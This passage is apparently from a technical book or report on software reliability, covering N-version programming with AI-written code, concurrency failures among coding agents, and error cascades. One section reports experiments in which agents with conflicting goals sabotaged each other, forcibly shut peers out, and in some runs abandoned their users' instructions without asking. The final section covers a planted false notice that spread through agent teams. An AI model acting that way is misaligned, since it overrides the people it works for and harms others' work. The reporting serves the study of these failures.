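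For θ = 0.6 the formula gives 0.648, so the vote fails more often than a single version, and adding versions makes it worse because most programmers make the mistake. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is at least as good as a single version on average, provided that no input causes more than half of the possible programs to fail. Reaching a very low failure rate may still take many versions. In one of their hypothetical examples, where no input had a θ above 0.1, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the failures had been independent.

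### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, for example a different programming language or algorithm, each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail is then

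P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method has its own difficult 1% of inputs, with θ = 0.1 on those and zero elsewhere. If the difficult inputs are the same for both methods, the versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. If half of them are the same, the versions fail together 50 times as often. If none are the same, the versions never fail together. The rate matches independence only if the methods share one in a hundred of their difficult inputs.

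That condition is hard to meet because many inputs are difficult for reasons that have little to do with the method. Landing in wind shear, for example, is a complicated physical problem whatever language the software is written in. Littlewood and colleagues admit that negative correlation may be unlikely in practice. Different methods can still be worth using, since any reduction in overlap lowers the joint failure rate.

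### Versions written by AI

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, so N-version programming has been used mostly in aircraft, railways and other safety-critical systems. AI models can now write dozens of versions cheaply, and in 2026 three groups of researchers tested whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models in total, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

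Of these 48 AI-written versions, 21 failed at least once. (Knight and Leveson's original table also shows 21 versions with failures, out of 27, not the 24 that Ron and colleagues report.) Two or more of the AI-written versions failed together on 429 tests, against an expected 115. Using different programming languages and agents did not prevent this. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages.

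Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, they fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The circle error looks more like a mistake in geometry, like the students' mistake about angles in 1986.

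Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible three-version votes. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical version, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of all single-version failures. Without that program, the single-version average is about 173.

Voting removed the scattered errors, and a single shared mistake seems to explain almost all the failures that remained. About 68% of the groups of three never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Eckhardt and Lee's formula would give this result if about three in eight versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three would then fail on those inputs 32% of the time, only slightly less often than a single version.

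In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, about 72% did.

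Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. This was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 27% of the possible improvement, compared with 44% when they came from different models. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly helped.

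Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same tests. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Comparing failures on a limited set of tests may therefore make programs look more diverse than they are.

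Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so these figures do not measure the everyday rate of joint failure. The figures do suggest that simply asking one model for several solutions is a poor way to get diversity.

Almeida and colleagues compared programs written by 14 AI models with archived programs that people wrote before language models were common, using three contest problems. They paired the programs and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed on the same test. For one problem, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, pairs of human-written programs were 212 times as reliable as single programs, pairs of AI-written programs 119 times, and mixed pairs 407 times. If the failures had been independent, pairs would have been 100,000 times as reliable.

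Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did better because the two kinds of program tended to fail on different inputs, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for another problem, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. Some mixed pairs on this problem failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

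Some of the largest improvements deserve less weight. One combination of human-written programs and programs from small open models appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because the open models' programs failed often but haphazardly, and the human-written program accounted for almost all of the pair's reliability.

Counting a failure only when both programs fail works for a reactor shutdown system in which either program can stop the reactor. It is less useful for a retailer whose two programs give different stock counts.

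The three studies disagree about whether using different programming languages reduces shared failures. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing C++ with Java often helped a great deal, Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit, and Ron and colleagues found the same failures in every language. Differences in the tasks may explain this. Using a different language can prevent mistakes caused by how a particular language handles numbers or memory, but it won't prevent mistakes caused by misunderstanding the geometry of circles.

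### Whether diversity still pays

Voting can be useful even when failures are far from independent. Knight and Leveson's reply gives the average failure rates of single versions and three-version votes in their own experiment, the NASA study and an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly. The table also includes results from Ron and colleagues. The last column is approximate because it applies the independence formula to the average failure rate of a single version.

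| Experiment | One version | Vote of three | Vote of three if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ron and colleagues | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 0.0000005 |

Votes among Knight and Leveson's versions failed about 27 times as often as they would have if the versions had failed independently, but still only about a seventeenth as often as single versions. Votes among Kelly's versions failed at close to the rate expected under independence, but they were of little use because the versions were so poor that even independent ones would often have failed together. (His 100 tests may also have been unusually difficult.) How close the failures are to being independent is therefore a bad guide to whether a second or third version is worth adding.

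Voting is better compared with other uses of the same money. A vote that includes weak versions can be less reliable than the best version alone. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models for voting reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of the two models reached 0.98 alone. With AI-written programs, using the strongest model available may be cheaper and better than a vote. The case for voting is stronger when several models are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

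Agreement between versions is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten models each write ten repairs for each of 525 bugs in real Java programs. The best model fixed 112 bugs, and the ten models between them fixed 205. The researchers then selected ten of the 100 repairs for each bug. When they chose the ten most similar to the rest, the selection included a working repair for only 22 to 25 bugs, depending on how they measured similarity. Choosing repairs that differed as much as possible raised this to between 157 and 164.

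Unlike an ordinary vote, the experiment used measures that compared the text of the repairs instead of their results, and then ran tests to determine whether any of the ten worked. A group of near-copies was bound to do badly. But the experiment does show that diversity is most useful when there is a reliable way to check answers, because a single correct version is then enough, even an unusual one that would lose a vote.

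Agreement between versions is therefore a poor substitute for testing, though early supporters of N-version programming had hoped to use it that way. Comparing versions would find the faults that a vote could correct anyway and miss those that most versions share. Ordinary testing may miss the shared faults too. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures.

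US aviation rules require failures of critical aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than one in a billion flight hours. Knight and Leveson argued that nobody had shown N-version programming to achieve this. Engineers can easily calculate such a figure for a few ordinary programs by assuming that the programs fail independently, but the experiments do not support the result.

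Cheap AI-written versions may still make diversity practical where it used to cost too much. *PatchyBFT* (2026), for example, proposes using language models to vary the software that groups of servers use to reach agreement, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. The evidence so far favours using different models, and pairing AI-written code with human-written code where possible. But people now write much of their code with AI, so the contrast that Almeida and colleagues found between AI-written code and older programs may be fading.

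Another option is to build one version and check it with different methods. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies, with faults in place of inputs. Repeating one kind of test brings diminishing returns, because the faults it missed the first time are probably hard for it to find. A different method, such as having someone inspect the code, may find them easily. Littlewood and colleagues consider real gains more plausible with this approach than with several versions of a program. The methods also do not have to produce answers that a voting program can compare.

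## Several systems writing to the same record

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment only read their inputs. When programs also change the record they read, correct programs can fail because of timing alone, since one may act on a value that another has since replaced. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name *concurrency control*. It now also arises with AI agents that edit the same code or manage the same machines.

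### Stale reads and lost updates

A system makes a *stale read* when it acts on a value that has changed since it read it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example with two agents that work on the same program:

1. Agent A reads the file utils.py, which contains a function named f_A.
2. Agent A begins to work out a new feature that uses this function.
3. Agent B, which is tidying up utils.py, renames the function func_A.
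4. Agent A writes its feature into another file, main.py, with a call to f_A.

The program now breaks because f_A no longer exists. Agent A's code was correct for the version of the file it had read, and if A had started a few minutes later, it would have used the new name.

In a *lost update*, one system silently overwrites a change that it has not seen:

1. Agent A reads utils.py, which contains one slow function and one with a bug.
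2. Agent B reads the same version of the file.
3. Agent A speeds up the slow function and writes the file back.
4. Agent B fixes the bug and writes the file back, with the slow function as it was in step 2.

Agent A's improvement disappears, and neither agent gets an error message. The same thing happened when the retailer's ordering software wrote 60 kettles over the delivery software's 30.

Both failures happen only if another system writes between a read and the write that depends on it. In an ordinary program this gap may last milliseconds. Agents' actions are just as quick, but Yang and colleagues point out that an agent may reason for seconds or minutes before it acts. Suppose that other agents change a file once an hour on average, at random times. The probability that the file changes during a gap of t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is about 1 in 360,000 for ten milliseconds and 1 in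 30 for two minutes.

Agents also tend to read widely before they start, for example by searching an entire codebase. If agent A has read 20 such files, there is a 49% chance that at least one changes within two minutes. Most of those changes will not matter to its task, but some may. Faster models would shorten that interval, but a company that used the extra speed to run more agents would also have more changes per hour.

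### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Ordinary software can also leave a long gap if something delays it, and this is how the Amazon outage began. AWS calls the program that draws up address plans the Planner, and the three programs that write them into the table Enactors. Each plan covers all the names for the database service in the region, and an Enactor works through them one at a time. Every write is a *transaction*, so it happens completely or not at all. If an Enactor finds another one updating the same name, it has to try again.

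The sequence, with the two Enactors labelled A and B, was as follows:

1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, then starts work on the names.
2. It has to retry several names and falls far behind.
3. The Planner keeps producing newer plans.
4. Enactor B takes one of the newest plans and quickly applies it to every name.
5. Enactor B starts a clean-up, which deletes any plan much older than the one it has just applied.
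6. At the same time, Enactor A reaches the service's main name and writes its old plan over the new one.
7. The clean-up deletes the old plan, and the main name loses all its addresses.

The check in step 1 failed because Enactor A never repeated it. Its result was correct at the time but had changed by step 6. The transactions could not prevent this because they ensured that A wrote its whole entry, but not that the entry came from the newest plan.

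The clean-up also relied on an outdated assumption. It deleted plans because of their age, apparently without checking whether any name still used them. With such a check, the main name would have kept its old addresses, some of which might still have worked.

Deleting a plan in use also left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the system. They traced the problem to the address records by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. Amazon then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing flaw before switching them on again.

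### An accident with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight, later developed a theory of accidents that fits this outage well. The theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives information back. It chooses its commands based on a *process model*, its representation of the process's current state.

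In this theory, an accident can happen because the process model differs from the real state, which leads the controller to give a command that would have been right in other circumstances. It can also happen because two controllers give the same process conflicting commands. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in AI systems, also points out that no component has to break.

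Two process models were wrong in the Amazon outage:

| Controller | What it assumed | Real state | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactor A | The plan in the table is older than mine | The plan in the table is newer | Write my plan |
| Enactor B's clean-up | Old plans are no longer in use | The main name is using an old plan | Delete old plans |

The Enactors also issued conflicting commands, since each was writing a different plan for the same name and the system did not choose between the plans at write time.

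STAMP draws attention to a risk that the beta-factor model leaves out. That model treats the three Enactors as spares and estimates how often all three will stop at once, but none had stopped when the addresses disappeared. With only one Enactor, there would have been no newer plan to overwrite, so the spares Amazon had installed for resilience made the accident possible.

STAMP does not supply probabilities, and it is flexible enough to fit almost any accident in hindsight. The UK flight plan software, for instance, had a wrong model of where one aircraft would leave British airspace. The theory is therefore more useful for finding hazards in a design than for estimating how often they will cause harm.

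### Locks, version checks and notification

Database engineers usually aim for *serializability*, which means that systems running at the same time produce the same result as if they had run one after another in some order.

A *lock* makes other systems wait. Under *two-phase locking*, a standard method, a system locks each record before reading or changing it and keeps every lock until it has finished with all the records. This prevents both stale reads and lost updates, but a slow system delays the others. If Enactor A had locked the whole address table until it finished its plan, it could not have overwritten a newer plan, but its delay would have stopped the other two Enactors from working. Locks can also cause a *deadlock*, in which two systems each wait for a record that the other has locked.

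A *version check* lets systems work without waiting for each other and looks for conflicts when they write. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose the retailer's ordering software reads a count of 40 at version 7, and the delivery software then writes 30, which becomes version 8. When the ordering software tries to write 60 based on version 7, the database rejects the change. The ordering software reads the count again, adds its 20 kettles to 30 and writes 50. The database has to compare the versions and make the change in one indivisible step, or another write could happen in between. Checking the plan's number this way would have stopped Enactor A at step 6.

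To prevent stale reads, the check also has to cover records the system has only read. In the first coding example, agent A writes to main.py, which nobody else has touched, so only a check on utils.py would reveal the problem. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called STORM that does this. STORM rejects a change if any file the agent has read has since changed, then sends the agent the current contents of the file it wanted to edit and a list of the other files that have changed. It then briefly reserves the file the agent wanted to edit, so that two agents cannot keep causing each other's changes to be rejected.

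*Notification* means sending a system a message when something it has read changes, so that the system can read it again. The message has to arrive in time, and the system has to work out which parts of its task the change affects.

Many coding tools try to avoid conflicts by giving each agent its own files to edit, or its own copy of the code to merge later. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why separate files are not enough. In its example, two agents work on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A has to find and repair three services that received a bad version of the software in a faulty update. Agent B has to prepare a *canary*, a trial copy of one service that will later receive a small share of real traffic.

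Agent A lists the affected services. At 4.5 seconds, agent B reads which version its service is running, and at 6.1 seconds it creates the canary with that version. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repairs the three services on its list, but the canary is not on it. Both agents report success, but the canary has the bad version. Neither agent changed anything that the other changed. If either had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the good version.

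### What CoAgent and S-Bus guarantee

Lyu and colleagues argue that the classical methods work poorly for AI agents. An agent may hold a lock for minutes, or lose minutes of expensive reasoning when a version check fails. Agents that manage live systems often cannot delay a change until a check passes, because they need to see its effect before taking the next step.

The CoAgent system relies on agents to repair their own work. It puts the agents in order at the start. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected part of its work. Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones because agents that notified each other might never finish. For example, if one agent had to set x to half of y and another had to set y to half of x, each correction would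 require another.

CoAgent also handles writes that arrive in the wrong order, usually by undoing the later agent's change, then applying both in the right order. Every tool therefore needs a way to reverse its effects. An irreversible action, such as a payment, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in the chosen order. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed alone, that it acts only through tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and that it responds correctly to notifications. The last assumption, which database designers don't need, makes the guarantee depend on a language model's judgement.

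Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten tasks from two benchmarks, each paired with a second task they wrote to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Average speed (one agent at a time = 1) | Time for the canary task | Version on the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Good |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Bad |
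| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Good |
| Version checks, with a restart after a conflict | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Good |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Good |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within about 5% of the accuracy of running one agent at a time, though in five of its 100 runs an agent wrongly dismissed a notification as irrelevant. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and version checks caused an average of 0.95 restarts. Version checks also used 83% more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) than running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 15% more. The tasks were designed to conflict, so the 13% figure does not show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. The experiment ran only two agents at a time, and locks and restarts might do even worse with more.

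*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) takes a more traditional approach that requires less of the agents. The system sits between the agents and their shared records, and it logs which version of each record an agent has requested. When the agent tries to write, S-Bus rejects the change if any other record in that agent's log has changed since the agent requested it. This guarantees that no agent writes based on an outdated record, as long as the agent obtained that record through S-Bus during the session.

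Khan tested S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, with many agents competing for the same records. None of the 427,308 resulting conflicts corrupted a record in any of the three systems. S-Bus is therefore no safer than an ordinary database with version checks, but it is more convenient because agents do not have to declare what they have read.

S-Bus's weak point is that it detects only some of the agents' reads. In one of Khan's workloads, only 26.1% of the records agents referred to in a given step came from a request in that step. The rest were already in the agents' conversation history. Keeping the log for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the records agents reported using, but agents often named records they had not used. Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

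Preventing stale reads with S-Bus did not reliably produce better work. In a planning exercise, 590 of 639 writes relied on stale data without S-Bus, and none of 638 did with it. But in a separate test, in which each agent wrote its own record, an AI judge found the final result coherent every time, whether the agents had read fresh or stale data. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, the text contradicted itself more often with S-Bus (in every run) than without it (in 85.6% of runs). S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including contradictory ones, while without it later contributions overwrote many earlier ones.

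### How many agent failures are concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues claim that many failures researchers blame on poor communication between agents are really concurrency failures. They limit the claim to systems in which agents read or change shared data during long periods of reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures found in records of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. This classification, known as MAST, now covers 1,642 records.

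One of its three groups is "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues give its share of failures as 36.9% and name stale reads and inconsistent data as the underlying cause. Lyu and colleagues also cite the group, as more than a third of all failures, to show that the problem is already common. The latest version of the study puts it at 32.35%, made up as follows:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
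|---|---|
| An agent's actions do not match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification when it should | 6.8% |
| A conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds useful information | 0.85% |

These figures do not support the reinterpretation. None of the six types is defined by timing, and fresh data would not help an agent that reasons its way to one action and then takes another. The last three types are perhaps the most likely to include agents with an outdated view, and together they account for about 5% of failures. Some of the drifting may also begin with a stale read, but to find out, someone would have to check the records for when each agent read and wrote.

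The way these systems work is another reason for doubt. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), they have a shared workspace, so agents could in principle overwrite one another. But in ChatDev, one of the seven, agents discuss a software project in pairs, one stage after another, so they have little opportunity to make simultaneous changes. Cemri and colleagues themselves blame the agents' weak "theory of mind", their failure to work out what other agents know and need. *ToMAS* (2026), a small benchmark based on the MAST failures, adopts the same explanation.

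Yang and colleagues have a somewhat better case with Silo-Bench, a benchmark in which 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting answers too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. They attribute the early answers to the lack of a rule that makes agents wait for one another, and the failures to agree to conflicting states that exist at the same time. Timing is clearly involved in an early answer, but an agent may also submit early because it wrongly treats its information as complete. Yang and colleagues say they leave more rigorous testing to later work.

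A better test is to change how agents share a workspace while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Liu and colleagues did this with a benchmark in which agents implement 16 Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four agents writing code, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents with separate copies of the code, 65.4% for agents that were only told to stay out of each other's files, and 66.4% for a single agent.

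The difference of 17 to 19 points is large, but version checks may not explain all of it, because STORM's agents also left comments about the purpose of their code and could see each other's latest work. The comparison with a single agent depends on the model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had a slightly higher average than STORM, although STORM did much better than separate copies and passed more tests in total.

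The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Yang and colleagues make. When several agents edit the same code at once, how conflicts are handled can greatly affect the result. Nobody has yet shown that concurrency causes a large share of agents' failures in general. In Xia and colleagues' historical Django tasks, combining two agents' changes almost never caused a failure.

### Larger teams of agents

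In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The agents shared a discussion forum and a code repository. To change the code, an agent submitted a *pull request*, which someone then had to merge into the main version.

Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a steeply falling share of their pull requests as teams grew. In teams of 80, they opened 876 pull requests on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6 but closed only a few. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model to combine a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files, though its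 agents still did not share much.

Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, even those with a high merge rate. They had baffling interfaces and ran at speeds that did not suit people. The merge rate measures whether agents can combine their work, which is only part of working together. Keeping to separate files, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did, prevents lost updates but still allows stale reads, as the canary example showed.

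Using one model for a whole team of agents may make conflicts more likely. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Similar agents will sometimes choose the same name or file, so the similarity that leads systems to miss the same errors can also cause conflicts between them.

### Conflicts that version checks cannot fix

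One way to recognise a concurrency failure is to ask whether it would still have happened if the systems had worked one at a time. The canary would have had the good version whichever agent went first. At Amazon, the newest plan would have stayed in place whichever Enactor went first, because an Enactor going second with an older plan would have checked it and found it out of date. Locks, version checks or notification could have prevented either failure. If no order would satisfy everyone, the instructions are at fault. Lyu and colleagues make the same distinction. They assume that every order leaves each agent able to succeed, and they class any other case as a specification failure.

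A version check misses some conflicts that pass this test. Two agents may write the same helper function in different files but expect it to take different inputs. If neither has read the other's file, every version number is up to date, but the code is incompatible. An agent that started after the other had finished would probably have found the existing function and used it. STORM's comments about purpose are meant to help with such conflicts, and running the tests for both tasks on the combined code may catch those the comments miss. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents work through code, lists such conflicts of meaning among the field's open problems.

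Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals that could not all be met, whatever order the agents worked in. Three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time. A version check would not have prevented the conflict, because an agent could read the newest version of the program, see that it was in the wrong language and replace it with a valid write.

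With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The runs ended in different ways:

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting the others out by force, or did not end at all. Dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs reached some settlement within two hours. In some of the Mythos Preview runs, one agent first won by force and then gave way to a truce.
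- With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though again some went through a period of force first.

In STAMP's terms, the agents were giving conflicting commands to the same process and had wrong models of each other. Many of the truces began when agents recognised that the others were following different instructions and had no hostile intent. They then cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. This seems the right response, because only someone with authority over all three tasks could say which language the program should be in. Companies could avoid such conflicts by making one person or system responsible for each shared record before the work starts.

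Some of the Mythos 5 agents instead settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program run best. The losing agents dropped their users' instructions and handed the code to the winner. This left two of the three tasks undone, and the agents did not ask their users first. Anthropic still counts this as a peaceful outcome.

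## Errors that spread from one system to the next

A version check can ensure that a system acts on the latest entry in a record, but not that the entry is true. In a cascade through a shared record, other systems treat an error as fact, and some of them write further errors based on it. For example, a misread invoice might produce a wrong delivery entry, which leads a retailer's pricing software to halve a price. The software records the new price, and any program that reads it, perhaps to plan advertising, will work from a wrong figure even after someone has corrected the delivery entry.

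### The branching number

Whether a cascade dies out depends mainly on how many new errors each error produces. Epidemiologists use a similar number for the spread of infections. For a shared record, it is

R = readers × chance that a reader acts on the error × chance that it then writes a new one.

Suppose that 20 systems read each entry, that each has a 30% chance of acting on an error in it, and that a system that does so has a 10% chance of writing a new error. Then R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. The first error leads to 0.6 new errors on average, those lead to 0.36, and so on. The average total, counting the first error, is

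1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2.5.

On average, six systems act on each error, so the whole chain causes about 15 wrong actions. Individual chains vary a lot around these averages, and in this example 54% of first errors lead to no new ones.

With 40 readers, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. About two chains in three still end by chance, but the rest keep growing for as long as the model runs. The total rises steeply as R approaches 1. With 30 readers, an error leads to 10 errors on average, and with 32, to 25. A company that connects a few more systems each month may therefore notice little change until it is close to the threshold.

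The formula assumes that every error has the same number of readers, that readers act independently, that nobody corrects an error before they see it, and that there are always more systems to affect. In practice, a chain with R above 1 eventually runs out of new systems to affect. Correcting an error quickly lowers R because fewer readers see it. But R may rise during a cascade, because agents can find an error more convincing when several others repeat it. Reid and colleagues call this tendency conformity bias and list it separately from cascades.

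Errors also differ in how convincing they are. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that no system acts on them, while the other half have an R of 1.2 and lead to errors that are just as convincing. The average R is 0.6, which looks safe, but half of all errors can start a chain that grows without limit.

R also does not measure how often first errors occur. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the start, spread and correction of harmful behaviour as separate processes. It suggests that agents may rarely come up with a harmful shortcut themselves but readily copy one that another agent has adopted. If so, tests of single agents would find few problems, even in agents with a high R.

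### Complexity, thresholds and interdependence

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the operators are. Such systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning one step quickly triggers the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

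One of Perrow's main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed. Unaware that the reactor was losing water, they cut back the emergency cooling.

A shared record can add to both complexity and coupling. The retailer's pricing and delivery software never exchange messages, yet each can affect the other within seconds through the stock count. Processing updates once a day, after someone has reviewed them, would loosen the coupling. Perrow's theory provides no way to measure either property, and other researchers have pointed out that aircraft carriers seem to be both complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents.

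In Duncan Watts's mathematical model of cascades, published in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), each member of a network changes state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have changed. If that fraction is 18%, one changed neighbour is enough to change a member with five neighbours (20%) but not a member with six (about 17%).

Watts showed that a single change can spread across a large network only if enough of the easily influenced members are connected to one another. If links are random and each member changes once 18% of its neighbours have, this happens when members have between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer links the network is too fragmented, and with more, most members have too many neighbours for one to sway them. Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but reach almost every member, so a long history of small failures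 is weak evidence that a large one won't happen.

The choice between the branching formula and Watts's model depends on how a system reads the record. The branching formula, in which more readers per entry always means more risk, fits the retailer's pricing software because the software reads one stock count and acts on it. An agent that compares ten reports before acting is closer to Watts's model, provided that the reports do not all repeat the same source. In that model, adding sources per reader can reduce risk.

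In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev, Roni Parshani and colleagues studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. One failure can therefore disable a partner, cut off other nodes from the partner's network, and disable those nodes' partners in turn.

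A random network whose nodes have four links each on average keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. The collapse is sudden, with nearly a third of each network still working just before that point and almost nothing working just after it. Highly connected nodes help a single network survive random failures but make an interdependent pair more fragile.

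### Whether such models describe real failures

Power engineers have objected that abstract network models predict blackouts poorly. *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack, 2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared measures based only on the network's shape with blackout sizes from a model of electricity flow. For individual failures, the two were only mildly correlated, and they pointed to different attacks as the most damaging. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, and the next one to fail may be far away.

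In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali, Jason Veneman and colleagues reached a conclusion almost opposite to Buldyrev's. They modelled a power grid whose communication system helps to control a failure in progress. In all but the most extreme case, linking the two more closely made the grid less vulnerable. A simple interdependence model omits this benefit and includes only the harm that a connection can do.

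Defenders can reply that these models are meant to explain how a small failure can lead to a large collapse, not to predict a particular blackout. Hines and colleagues found some of the same overall trends in simple models and more detailed ones. Their study and Korkali's compared the simple models with the detailed ones, not with records of real blackouts.

The simple models also fit a wrong entry in a shared record better than they fit electricity, because each system that reads the entry gets a full copy and no load has to shift elsewhere. But the resulting outage may involve overload, as with the backlog that slowed Amazon's recovery. A model of which systems read which record would not have predicted that backlog.

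### Planted errors in teams of AI agents

The easiest way to measure a cascade among agents is to plant an error and follow it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Spark to Fire*, using six popular frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and including a reviewer agent did not reliably prevent this.

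Xie and colleagues then fitted a model with two probabilities to the results. The chance that an agent picked up the error from a given neighbour in one round ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on how the team was connected. The chance that an agent with the error corrected itself was at most 0.025 per round.

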